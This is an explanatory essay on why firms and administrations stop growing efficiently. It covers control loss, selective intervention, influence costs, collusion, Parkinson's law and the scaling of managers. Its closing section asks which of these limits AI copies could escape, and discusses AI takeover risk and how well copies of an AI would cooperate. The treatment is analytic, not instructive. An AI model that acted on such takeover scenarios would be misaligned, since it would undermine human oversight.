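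This delay grows slowly, but it can still matter because the figures age while the organization processes them. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) found that larger organizations gain by pooling different risks and by sharing information and costs, but lose because delay keeps recent information out of their decisions. Local managers can avoid some of the delay by making decisions themselves with fresher information. According to Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, this allows larger hierarchies but does not remove the limit on their size. At some size, the head office's decisions are worth less than they cost to make, and that size is smaller when the environment changes faster. Unlike Williamson's limit, this one would exist even if every message arrived without distortion.

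A hierarchy can also reduce communication. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models people who take time to absorb what others send them but get faster by specializing in one type of information. They work together in a firm when the gain from specialization outweighs the time spent communicating, and the efficient network is centralized. A central hub reduces the number of links, as the reporting tree described earlier does. Layers appear because the person at the center delegates, which happens only when that person is overloaded.

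### Passing only the hard problems upward

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed another reason for layers, in the theory behind the French study described earlier. Employees solve common problems themselves and pass rare ones up, so the firm doesn't have to teach everyone everything.

The theory gives a simple formula for the span of control. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share q of them. If answering a question takes a fraction h of the manager's period, each worker uses up h(1 − q) of the manager's time, and the manager can support

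s = 1/[h(1 − q)]

workers. If workers solve 90% of their problems and an answer takes half a period, the span is 20.

Easier communication lowers h. Halving h would double the span if workers' knowledge stayed the same, but easier communication also makes learning less worthwhile, so workers learn less and ask more. In Garicano's model, the span still widens because managers' time is expensive, but the increase can be small. Suppose a share e^(−z) of problems is harder than level z, learning to solve everything up to level z costs 0.1z, and each solved problem is worth 1. In a firm with one layer of managers that maximizes its net output per person, halving h from 0.5 to 0.25 widens the best span only from 11.9 to 12.6, and the share of problems that workers solve themselves falls from 83% to 68%.

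Halving the cost of learning, with h back at 0.5, has a much larger effect. The span widens from 11.9 to 22.6, and workers solve 91% of problems on their own. A technology that helps employees reach their boss may therefore do far less to flatten a firm than one that helps them find the answer themselves.

Garicano's hierarchy also limits the damage from garbled messages, because most problems are settled where they arise. If each level settles 80% of the problems that reach it, and each step up or down ruins 10% of the messages, about 95% of problems still get the right answer, no matter how many levels there are. By contrast, in Williamson's firm with the same 10% loss and five levels, workers carry out only 66% of what the chief executive wants. But Garicano's hierarchy works only if the people at the bottom can be trusted with the 80% of problems they settle, including those where their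 own interests differ from the firm's.

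## Why does one firm not run everything?

A firm that can't afford another layer of managers can leave some of its work to other firms. Coase starts from this choice in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Workers change departments within a firm because a boss orders it, but they move between firms for better pay, without being told to. Coase asks why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate people this way, and why there is more than one firm if orders work better.

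Coase's answer to the first question was that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for every purchase. A long-term contract avoids repeated negotiation, but buyers who don't yet know what they will need can't specify the details. An employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, so one contract is enough and the employer can decide the details later.

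His answer to the second question was that organizing work inside a firm also costs something, and that this cost rises as the firm grows. The person in charge may find each additional transaction harder to organize, or put people and equipment to worse use. Staff may also cost more, since some capable people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organizing it in another firm.

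For example, suppose every outside purchase costs a firm $100 in searching and haggling. Organizing a transaction inside costs $40, plus one cent for each transaction the firm already organizes. The thousandth inside transaction costs about $50, so the firm should handle it itself. It should stop at about 6,000, when one more would cost $100. The average inside transaction still costs $70 at that point, but the decision depends on the cost of the next one, as in the claims office described earlier.

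This theory is weak because it fits almost anything. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, cites the complaint that anyone free to choose the transaction costs can explain any firm. The theory needs a convincing reason why organizing gets more expensive as a firm grows, and Coase did little more than list possible reasons.

### The puzzle of selective intervention

Suppose a manufacturer buys its main supplier and tells the supplier's managers to carry on as before. The head office steps in only when the two businesses would otherwise waste months bargaining, and settles the matter with an order. The merged firm would do as well as two separate firms most of the time and better the rest. It could keep buying companies this way until it owned the whole economy. Williamson calls this policy *selective intervention* and asks why it fails.

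The puzzle rules out many simple explanations of why large firms are inefficient. Control loss, for instance, harms a firm only as far as its workers depend on orders from the top, and divisions left alone need few orders. The same puzzle arises for whole countries. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, quote a 1929 address to the American Economic Association in which the speaker argued that a socialist state could match capitalism by copying it. The state would give citizens an income and produce whatever they chose to buy.

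One answer is that the supplier's managers won't carry on as before, because they no longer own the business. An owner who cuts costs keeps the savings. The merged firm could try to recreate this incentive by letting a division's managers keep its profit, but the head office controls the accounts. If a division makes a part for $80 and used to sell it for $100, the head office can set the internal price at $85 and shift most of the profit elsewhere in the firm. If the managers then cut the cost to $75, the head office can lower the price again. Managers who expect this have little reason to cut costs. They may also overwork the machines and neglect maintenance, since they don't own the machines and can always resign.

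When General Motors bought EDS, a computer-services company, it tried unusually hard to preserve strong incentives there. Williamson reports that this led to long disputes, partly because EDS disliked the internal prices General Motors proposed. Most firms instead give division managers weaker incentives and supervise them more closely. This reduces disputes but adds bureaucracy, and the managers have less reason to work hard than owners would.

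### Promises to stay out

A head office can promise to interfere in a division only with good cause, but the division's managers can't tell whether the cause it announces is real. Williamson compares this promise to Odysseus ordering his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. In Williamson's version, the crew may loosen the ropes if the ship is in danger, but when Odysseus shouts that he sees danger, they can't tell whether he has spotted rocks or only wants to reach the Sirens. Separate firms can take a broken contract to court, but courts rarely enforce a promise that a head office makes to its own division.

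Even a wise and honest head office would have trouble keeping such promises. Milgrom and Roberts describe a company that motivates its staff by promising to promote whoever produces the most. Once the work is done, the company does better to promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. The staff expect this, so they build up their credentials at the expense of their current work.

Milgrom and Roberts call this kind of loss an *influence cost*. People spend time trying to sway their superiors, and superiors make worse decisions because the reports they receive are slanted. Firms can limit the lobbying, but the remedies have drawbacks. Promotion by seniority leaves little to lobby for, but it puts less qualified people in important jobs. Some universities make each school rely on its own income so that deans can't take money from one another's budgets, but then the university can't easily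 move money to where it would do the most good.

We can use a standard model of contests to estimate how large these costs might become. Suppose n equal divisions compete for a budget worth V, and each division's chance of winning is its share of all the lobbying. A division that spends x while the others together spend y gains V·x/(x + y) − x on average. If each division chooses the x that maximizes this gain, given what the others spend, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. With a budget of $1 million, two divisions waste $500,000 between them, and ten waste $900,000. The total never reaches $1 million for any number of divisions. In this model, the waste in a large firm depends mostly on how much money the head office can hand out at its discretion. A head office that gave up this discretion would avoid the waste, but it could no longer make the interventions that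 were the reason for merging.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate their argument with Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses tied to production. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. A Tenneco executive explained that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone", a requirement that did not cover Houston while it was a separate company. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that the head office saw a chance to cut generous pay, or that other divisions envied it. One case doesn't show how common this is, and people often leave after a takeover for other reasons.

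### When supervisors and staff collude

Selective intervention also requires the head office to know when something is wrong, but supervisors may collude with workers to hide it. Tirole (1985) argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication in a hierarchy.

Suppose a supervisor earns a $1,000 bonus for reporting a worker's mistake, and the report would cost the worker $1,500. If the worker offers the supervisor a favor worth $1,200 for staying silent, both are better off. The firm can prevent this by raising the bonus above $1,500, but it then pays more for honest reports, and the larger bonus may tempt supervisors to invent mistakes.

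Collusion does less damage when reports are harder to fake. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, modeled an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and found that collusion adds no cost if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly meaning evidence the supervisor can't make up. Collusion is therefore less of a risk for a firm that can count finished parts than for one that relies on a supervisor's opinion of how well someone designs parts.

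### Can't or won't?

The main answers so far imply that a firm can't leave its divisions alone and still get the benefits of owning them. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that most firms could do so but won't. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* compares a dozen separate companies with a dozen divisions of one large firm. As far as possible, the divisions publish the same accounts as the companies. Their managers have the same incentives as the companies' managers, and investors can buy shares whose value follows a single division. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain from coordination and otherwise stays out.

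If the answer is "can't", the imitation is never good enough. For example, outsiders may respect a division manager less than a chief executive, so the job attracts weaker candidates. If the answer is "won't", the imitation would work, but few chief executives would choose it.

Hanson finds the second kind more plausible because the arrangement would leave the chief executive with little to do. Such a chief executive should arguably earn less than the division managers, which is awkward for someone who has higher status and chooses those managers. Firms that need an active chief executive should pay more for one. If nobody is sure how much management a firm needs, its chief executive can seem to deserve higher pay by intervening too often.

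This account of chief executives is believable, but it doesn't explain why owners tolerate them. An investor could buy an over-managed firm, appoint someone who doesn't interfere, and keep the gains. Hanson concedes that the problems don't sound insurmountable and may just not have a solution yet. The "can't" answers explain why even a modest chief executive might fail, since the division managers would still have to believe that the chief executive will stay modest.

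Milgrom and Roberts describe American holding companies of the early twentieth century whose head offices did little more than partly replace bankers and capital markets. So owners can leave their businesses largely alone. But a holding company gains little from owning several businesses if it never intervenes, and frequent intervention brings back the problems of lobbying and broken promises.

The two kinds of limit have different remedies. A chief executive without vanity would remove a "won't" limit, but the firm could remove a "can't" limit only by finding a way to make its promises credible or its reports reliable.

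### What the head office can't know

Most of these problems would disappear if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing, but *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes one that would remain. Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, though much of his argument also applies to a very large firm.

Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as knowing that a machine is idle or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but a planner who collects statistics loses most of this local knowledge, because statistics combine things that differ in location and quality. For example, a report of 400 idle machine-hours a week doesn't show that most of them fall on Tuesday nights, in a plant where nobody on duty can operate the machine.

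Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and can learn it easily from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

In an incentive problem, an employee has a reason to hide or distort useful information, so better pay or more loyal staff would help. Hayek's problem would remain even if perfectly loyal employees sent everything they know to the head office, because the details are too numerous and change too quickly for it to use them all. Faster communication might help, if the head office could also absorb what it received.

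Hayek's argument limits how much a head office should decide, not how large a firm can be, because a firm can delegate decisions to the people on the spot and set internal prices to guide them. This creates the incentive problem, since managers whose bonuses depend on those prices will fight over them, as EDS did. The firm could settle these disputes by copying prices from outside markets, but a firm that ran everything would have no outside prices to copy.

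### A test on 784 manufacturers

Few researchers have tried to measure these losses. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) summarizes a test on 784 American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million. The test covers four problems that Williamson expected to grow with a firm's size. Company accounts don't show these problems directly, so Canbäck used indirect measures and estimated how each was related to profitability and to growth from 1993 to 1998.

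In the table, an effect of −0.61 means that when a problem is one standard deviation worse, growth is 0.61 standard deviations lower. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Problem | Stand-in | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated employees | Labor cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Managers out of touch | Age of the company | 638 | −0.61* | −0.46 |
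| | Years its officers have served | 163 | (same) | (same) |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Distorted communication | Number of levels in the hierarchy | 386 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Canbäck concludes that the first three problems hurt large firms, but the result for distorted communication was inconclusive. Economies of scale raised profitability. The advantages and disadvantages of size tended to cancel out, which would explain why large firms aren't obviously better or worse than smaller ones.

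This is weak evidence for a limit on firm size. Only two of the eight effects are clearly different from zero, and both have other explanations. Old companies may grow slowly because their markets have matured. Research spending usually reduces reported profit in the year a firm spends the money, whatever its incentives. Most firms lacked data on at least one stand-in, and the model as a whole fits the data poorly. Its chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch, is 9.25 times its degrees of freedom, and by a common rule of thumb it should be less than 5 times.

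The result for communication also depends on how the researchers set up the model. In *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price analyzed the same 784 firms with a different model and reported strong confirmation that distorted communication hurts performance. Williamson's theory of control loss centers on this problem, so the disagreement is a serious weakness.

### Can technology move the limit?

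Canbäck also notes that no American business had more than a million employees at the time of the research. But Walmart now employs about 2.1 million people worldwide, roughly 1.6 million of them in the United States, and Amazon employs more than 1.5 million worldwide. If firms keep passing supposed limits, perhaps size does little harm, or new technology can always allow them to grow larger.

These companies show that there is no fixed maximum headcount, but even Walmart employs only about one in a hundred American workers. Firms with fewer than 500 employees provide about 46% of private-sector jobs, according to the US Small Business Administration, and a typical firm above that threshold is still far smaller than Walmart.

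Coase expected technology to change the limit on firm size. He thought the telephone and telegraph would tend to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organize work across distances. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also affect the cost of using markets, so the telephone could shrink firms if it lowered that cost more than the cost of organizing work inside the firm.

Suppose the invented firm from earlier adopts a new technology that halves the rate at which its organizing costs rise, from one cent per transaction to half a cent. If outside purchases still cost $100 each, its best size doubles from 6,000 transactions to 12,000. But if the same technology also lowers the cost of an outside purchase to $60, the best size falls to 4,000. The firm should then shrink even though it organizes better than before, because the price of buying from outside has fallen even more.

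Twentieth-century America fits this view fairly well. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) reports that the 117 largest industrial firms held about 45% of industrial assets in 1931, in 1960 and again in 1994. The 200 largest nonfinancial companies held about 57% of nonfinancial assets in 1933 and about 40% in 1994. Communication and computing improved enormously over those decades, but the largest firms' share of assets did not grow. Antitrust law may have held them back too, and the figures stop before Amazon and Google became large, so they don't cover the internet's effect on firm size.

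New ways of organizing can also move the limit. In the 1920s, some large American companies began to split into divisions, each with its own managers for daily operations. Williamson explains that routine decisions had overwhelmed senior executives in the older type of firm, and that the new structure freed them to plan and to move money between divisions. This structure is a partial form of selective intervention, and its spread suggests the policy works up to a point.

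How large a firm can grow also depends on the kind of work it does. Coase thought that organizing costs rise faster when a firm's transactions are dissimilar. Walmart has more than 10,000 stores that do much the same thing and seldom need to coordinate with each other. Its size is therefore weak evidence that a firm could coordinate two million people on work in which each part depends on all the others.

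A large company can also direct far more work than its own employees do. Canbäck noted that in the 1990s Toyota employed about 110,000 people but had about a million in its sphere of influence, including those at its suppliers and partners.

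## Does administration grow faster than the organization?

Most comparisons between organizations show that large ones have proportionally fewer administrators than small ones, although administration has grown over time in many organizations. Many people believe the opposite, often citing Parkinson's law. Large organizations should also need proportionally more administrators if organizing gets more expensive as a firm grows, as Coase supposed.

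### Parkinson's law

In *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay for The Economist, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) claimed that a government department's staff grows at much the same rate whether its work increases, shrinks or disappears. He thought this happens because officials want subordinates but not rivals, and because they make work for each other.

He imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. A could share the job with an equal, B, but B would then compete with him for promotion. So A asks for two assistants, C and D, since a single assistant would be almost his equal. When C and D feel overworked, each gets two assistants of his own, and seven people now do what A once did alone. They are all busy, because every incoming letter goes from desk to desk for drafts and corrections. A then crosses out the corrections and sends the reply he would have written without them.

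Seven people have 21 possible links between them, so the story is partly a comic version of the communication burden described earlier. It also illustrates an agency problem, since A gains from having subordinates but the taxpayer pays for them.

### Counting the Admiralty's officials

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. By his figures, the navy shrank from 62 large warships and 146,000 officers and men in 1914 to 20 large warships and 100,000 officers and men in 1928. Over the same period, the number of Admiralty officials rose 78%, from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson called this 5.6% a year, which is 78% divided by 14 years, but the compound annual rate is 4.2%.

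His last figure seems to have the wrong date. Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament, gives the same 3,569 staff for March 1924, along with 99,477 naval personnel. By January 1928 the staff had fallen to 3,179, according to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1928), which is 54% more than in January 1914, not 78%. The other counts in the table come from Hansard (1920), Hansard (1922) and Hansard (1925).

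| Date | Admiralty headquarters staff |
|---|---|
| July 1914 | 2,072 |
| November 1918 | 10,637 |
| May 1920 | 6,472 |
| February 1922 | 4,411 |
| March 1924 | 3,569 |
| October 1925 | 3,328 |
| January 1928 | 3,179 |

Parkinson compared only two dates, which hid the First World War, when the staff grew fivefold. The staff then fell by 70% in less than ten years. He exempted departments at war from his law, but the law can't explain the peacetime decline.

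(He also reported 8,118 Admiralty staff in 1935, which would mean that the number more than doubled in seven years. That figure probably includes staff outside headquarters. On this wider count, Hansard (1925) already shows 7,971 in March 1925.)

Still, the Admiralty had half again as many officials in 1928 as in 1914, and a smaller navy to run. In 1925 the First Lord, the minister in charge, gave Parliament a long list of reasons for the growth. The staff of 1914 had worked excessive hours. The navy had switched from coal to oil, so it now had to run its own fuel stations and tankers. Its list of stores had grown from 33,000 items to 76,000. In the accounts department, 97 of the 243 additional people handled a new marriage allowance and the change from monthly to weekly payments.

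Parkinson was therefore wrong to say that the work could not have increased. But the First Lord was defending his own budget, and some of his reasons fit Parkinson's argument. Closer control by the Treasury meant more letters to the Treasury, and more staff needed more buildings, which needed more messengers and cleaners. The Press Association reported in January 1928 that a parliamentary committee thought the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the navy. The figures show that a headquarters doesn't have to shrink along with the organization it runs, but not how many of the new officials were unnecessary.

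### When promotion creates staff

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned the story of A and his assistants into a model. Each year, an official who is still waiting for promotion has a chance p of getting it, and every promotion brings in r new subordinates. A share γ of officials quits each year, and the rest retire after a fixed number of years. If q is the share of unpromoted officials who have reached retirement, their total number changes each year by a factor of

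(1 − γ + (r − 1)p)(1 − q).

The staff grows exponentially if this factor is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

In simpler terms, the staff grows if r times the chance that a recruit is ever promoted is more than 1. In Parkinson's story, each promotion brings two new subordinates, so a department grows if more than half of its recruits are eventually promoted. If 1% quit each year and careers last forty years, an annual promotion chance of 2.2% is enough for growth. If the chance is 5%, the staff grows by almost 4% a year.

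So growth is not inevitable even if officials behave as Parkinson described. A department that promotes few people, or promotes them without giving them assistants, will shrink. The model also leaves out whoever pays the salaries, and the Admiralty's staff fell after the war because ministers and Parliament wanted to save money. Klimek and colleagues worked out what Parkinson's account implies, but they did not test whether departments grow this way.

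### Larger organizations have fewer managers per person

Parkinson wrote about change over time, but sociologists have more often compared organizations of different sizes. In *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970), Peter Blau used data on American public employment agencies and their branches, and found that size affects the share of administrators in two opposite ways. In a larger organization each supervisor can oversee more people, which lowers the share. But a larger organization also divides into more specialties, departments and levels, and coordinating them takes up supervisors' time, which raises the share. The first effect is usually larger, partly because organizations add subdivisions more slowly as they grow.

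Later work mostly agrees. *Size and Administrative Intensity in Organizational Divisions* found that administrative staff grew less than proportionately with output-related measures of size in 46 local divisions of an electricity distributor.

The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, discussed earlier, has the widest range of data. They counted "regulators", the members of a system that keep the others from interfering with each other. In companies, agencies and universities, these are managers. In cities they are lawyers, and in cells they are genes that switch other genes on and off.

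| System | Regulators | Scaling exponent | Change in regulators per member when size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bacteria | Regulatory genes | 1.65 | +57% |
| Large bacteria | Regulatory genes | 1.37 | +29% |
| US cities | Lawyers | 1.28 | +21% |
| US federal agencies | Managers | 0.94 | −4% |
| Norwegian companies | Managers | 0.91 | −6% |
| US universities | Managers | 0.85 | −10% |
| South Korean companies | Managers | 0.72 | −18% |

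A Norwegian company with ten times as many employees as another typically has about eight times as many managers. This estimate comes from 802 companies, and the margin of error for its scaling exponent is 0.88 to 0.93. An exponent of 1 would mean that managers increase in proportion to employees, so the difference is small but real. The estimate also fits the payroll data, in which managers at larger companies have more direct reports.

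The figure for lawyers is less convincing. Big cities attract law firms that serve clients all over the country, so their extra lawyers may have little to do with conflicts among residents.

### Why splitting up helps

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between exponents to which members of a system can interfere with each other. In a *well-mixed* system, any member can interfere with any other, so the number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the system's size, and so does the number of regulators. Bacteria are close to well-mixed because their genes are not separated into compartments.

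Such a system can't grow beyond a certain size. Suppose a fraction f of all pairs of workers clashes, each manager can settle k clashes, and a manager costs c times what a worker produces. Then N workers need fN(N − 1)/(2k) managers, whose pay equals the firm's entire output when

N = 1 + 2k/(fc).

In the earlier example, f is 0.2, k is 10 and c is 0.5, so the limit is 1 + 20/(0.2 × 0.5), or 201 workers. If managers could settle twice as many clashes, the limit would rise only to 401.

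Dividing the firm removes the limit. Suppose that workers clash only within their own division, and that setting up a division costs as much as two workers produce. A thousand workers in 50 divisions of 20 need 190 managers, whereas an undivided group of 1,000 would need 9,990. Paying for the 190 managers and the 50 divisions uses up the output of 195 workers, leaving the output of the other 805. With 10,000 workers in 500 divisions, the number of managers, the total cost and the remaining output are all ten times as large, so the exponent is 1.

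With these numbers, a firm of fewer than 40 workers does better without compartments. This may be why start-ups can manage without departments at first and then need them quite suddenly.

The model mainly assumes that divisions rarely get in each other's way, and whether that is true depends on the work. Yang and colleagues did not measure how separate the departments were, but they found that organizations with a wider variety of occupations have more managers than their size predicts. The correlation was 0.59 across industries but only 0.20 across federal agencies. A firm whose divisions all do similar things should therefore be cheaper to manage than one of the same size that does many different things, as Coase expected.

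### The coordination that managers don't do

Wikipedia keeps a record of every change, so researchers can measure coordination by ordinary members as well as by people in charge. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies 26,014 of Wikipedia's most important articles, treating each as a small organization whose size is the number of people who have ever edited it.

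Contributors coordinate by discussing an article on its "talk page" and by reverting (undoing) each other's changes. Both activities grow with the number of contributors to the power of about 1.3. Administrators also keep order by blocking users and locking pages, and bots automatically repair vandalism and bad references. Administrators' activity grows with an exponent of about 0.9, and bots' activity with an exponent of about 0.7. So when the number of contributors doubles, discussion and reverting per contributor rise by about 23%, while administrators' activity per contributor falls by about 7%.

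Both results can hold at once because contributors form clusters that mostly deal with their own members. The number of clusters grows with an exponent of about 0.7, and the number of administrators and bots grows roughly in line with it. Doubling an article's contributors therefore produces about 62% more clusters, each 23% larger. If everyone in a cluster can disagree with everyone else, disagreements per cluster rise by 52%, and total disagreements are about 2.5 times as numerous. Administrators need to step in only when a cluster can't settle a dispute itself, and that happens less often as its members build up rules and precedents. (Yoon and colleagues chose the assumption about who disagrees with whom to match the data, so the match doesn't confirm it.)

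Yoon and colleagues also extended the trends to estimate when an article would become unproductive. They projected that contributors would undo one edit in three on an article with about 16,500 contributors, and every edit on one with about 642,000, which is far more than any real article has. Even the one-in-three rate overstates the problem, because popular articles attract vandals, and undoing vandalism is useful, quick and often done by a bot.

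This study shows that the evidence from Blau onwards, which counts managers, misses coordination by everyone else. Suppose a firm of 100 people has 10 managers and loses another 10% of its working time to coordination among colleagues. If it grows to 1,000 people with Wikipedia's exponents, it will have 79 managers, so their share falls from 10% to 8%. But the share of time lost to coordination among colleagues doubles to 20%. Total coordination therefore rises from 20% of the firm's capacity to 28%, although someone counting only managers would conclude that the firm had become more efficient.

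Nobody has shown that the exponent of 1.3 applies to companies, where managers can stop people from arguing. But coordination could still take a lot of time. Yoon and colleagues cite a survey in which university faculty spent about 45% of their working hours on meetings, email, scheduling and similar tasks. At that rate, a thousand professors would do as much coordination as 450 full-time administrators, which a count of administrators would not include.

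### Comparing organizations and following them

Blau and Parkinson could both be partly right because comparing large and small organizations in the same year can't reveal a change that affects all of them. New laws, new technology and higher expectations may give every university more administrative work each decade, whatever its size.

In the invented example below, the number of managers is proportional to the number of employees raised to the power 0.85, the exponent for American universities. Over twenty years, the number of managers that a university of any given size needs also rises by 50%.

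| | 1,000 employees | 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 managers (20%) | 361 managers (18%) |
| Twenty years later | 300 managers (30%) | 541 managers (27%) |

In both years, the larger university has a smaller share of managers. If a university doubles in size over the twenty years, its share of managers rises from 20% to 27%. The share would have risen to 30% if the university had stayed the same size, so growth limited the increase, although the professors will probably blame growth for it.

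There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of comparison differ. In a nine-year study of 134 PhD-granting universities, Blau's theory explained the differences between universities better than the changes within them. On Wikipedia, coordination shifts from discussion towards rules and bots as an article gets older, but Yoon and colleagues did not see this shift in articles that merely had many contributors. Some of the bureaucracy in large organizations may therefore come from their age rather than their size.

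*Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) reports that administrative costs at British companies rose as a share of revenue over two decades, and suggests that the rise was concentrated among larger firms. If so, it could eventually cancel the advantage Blau found. The two findings don't directly conflict, though, because the paper measures costs rather than numbers of managers.

### Governments and universities as a test

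Parkinson's law predicts that administrations grow steadily in peacetime, whatever happens to their work. But the British civil service, excluding industrial workers, lost some 50,000 staff between 1951 and December 1955, according to Hansard (1955). Hansard's *Civil Service Staff Reductions* (1958) puts the reduction at 52,899 by 1957 and records the Chancellor, Derick Heathcoat-Amory, telling Parliament he believed that Parkinson's law "has been repealed". The civilian staff of the US executive branch also fell, from 3.8 million in 1945 to 2.8 million in 1979, according to figures in The Public Interest, a policy journal.

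The British civil service has since grown again. *Reversing Parkinson's Law*, an undated post by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, puts its staff at about 384,000 in 2016 and 508,000 when the post was written. The post argues that the work had not substantially changed and should have shrunk after Britain left the European Union. That is doubtful, because Britain also took back jobs that the EU had done for it, such as negotiating trade agreements. As with the Admiralty, the change in work is much harder to measure than the rise in staff.

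American universities are the most popular example of administrative growth. GBH's *New analysis shows problematic boom in higher ed administrators* (2014) reported that the number of administrators and professional staff on campuses had more than doubled since 1987. *Growth Beyond the Classroom* (2025), from the Martin Center, a policy group critical of university administration, found that non-faculty staff in the University of North Carolina system had grown faster than both enrollment and faculty. A union report covered in Willamette Week's *Union report finds Oregon's universities hired administrators* (2026) found that administrative hiring at four Oregon universities outpaced other hiring between 2015 and 2026.

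The North Carolina figures are less dramatic than critics suggest. Between the academic years 2015–16 and 2024–25, enrollment rose by 10.2%, faculty by 9.5% and non-faculty staff by 14.6%, according to Carolina Journal's *UNC System's real problem is administrative bloat*. The number of non-faculty employees per faculty member rose from 2.18 to 2.28, which increased their share of all employees by about one percentage point. The number of top administrators stayed flat or fell, so a count of executives alone would have shown administration shrinking relative to the university. Financial staff grew by 53.8%, and student affairs and IT staff also grew.

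Some of the new staff do things that universities did not do before. At the University of Nebraska, spending on administrative roles rose by $329 million in 25 years. News Channel Nebraska's *University of Nebraska now spends more on administrators and managers* links the increase partly to new dormitories, mental health services and staff who check that research follows the rules. Students may or may not want to pay for these additions, but they don't duplicate existing work. There is little good evidence on how much of the spending is waste. Kelchen (2026), in *An Analysis of Academic School Spending in Higher Education*, notes that there is little good research on administrative spending, and that most of it relies on broad accounting categories.

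*Colleges are cutting administrative jobs* (Marcus, 2026) reports new data suggesting that the decades-long growth in college employees who don't teach is starting to reverse. Many colleges expect deficits, and Higher Ed Dive reports that layoffs of both staff and faculty have continued in 2026. Kelchen found that when academic schools within universities cut jobs in difficult years, they disproportionately cut non-faculty employees and people with key administrative responsibilities.

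This is hard to reconcile with a law that officials multiply whatever happens, but it doesn't prove that the jobs were unnecessary. If professors now have to book their own rooms and file their own compliance forms, the number of administrators will fall while the amount of administration stays the same.

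## Which of these limits would copies of an AI escape?

All the evidence so far comes from organizations made of people. Some writers think it also applies to AI, because they regard the corporation as an existing kind of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) considers the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small, but argues that corporations are artificial creatures that already share the planet with us and act as intelligent agents.

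### Is a corporation a superintelligence?

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, develops the same comparison. It argues that organizations have goals, are much better at achieving them than any individual, and try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and even paying for AI research. It concludes that many organizations are already superhuman intelligences that work on improving themselves.

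Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI risk research institute, had objected that organizations are worse than individual people at many things, such as composing music. He added that human brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The post responds that only the skills an organization needs for its goals should count, and that organizations can also fill warehouses with computers.

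The first reader to reply thought organizations were a poor model for AI because they have severe diminishing returns. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway". The two remarks are compatible because an organization can keep gaining power while each new member adds less than the one before.

Readers then argued about whether every system with many parts has this problem. One thought so, because doubling the number of computers in a cluster doesn't halve the time a calculation takes. Another pointed to large databases, which divide their data among many machines and use a tree of directories to find it. Total communication among n machines then grows as n log n, so going from a thousand machines to a billion only triples the communication per machine. But this works only for tasks that the machines can do separately, just as Walmart's stores mostly operate separately. So diminishing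 returns aren't inevitable in every large system, but the database example doesn't show how to avoid them when every part of the work depends on the others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence that help to show where the comparison with corporations fails. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book, summarizes them. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together and are especially good at tasks they can divide. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however long they take.

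A corporation is at most partly a collective superintelligence. Bostrom reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. Corporations can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

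Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the same point with the board game Go. Microsoft could have entered its best player in a Go tournament in 2010, but the rest of the staff would hardly have made that player stronger. Thousands of engineers can each work on part of an airliner, however, so Boeing's best design is far better than anything one of its engineers could produce alone.

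Greater speed shortens even the parts of a job that can't be divided among more people. In the earlier example of a 100-day job that can't be fully shared, five people need 36 days even if communication takes no time, while one person working five times as fast would need 20. The diminishing returns of corporations are therefore weak evidence about how far a single AI could improve by becoming faster or smarter. They are more relevant to an AI that grows by running more copies of itself, since those copies would have to work together. Arbital lists perfectly cooperative copies among the advantages of an AI over a corporation, but whether copies would cooperate that well is the main point in dispute.

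### If every worker had the same aim

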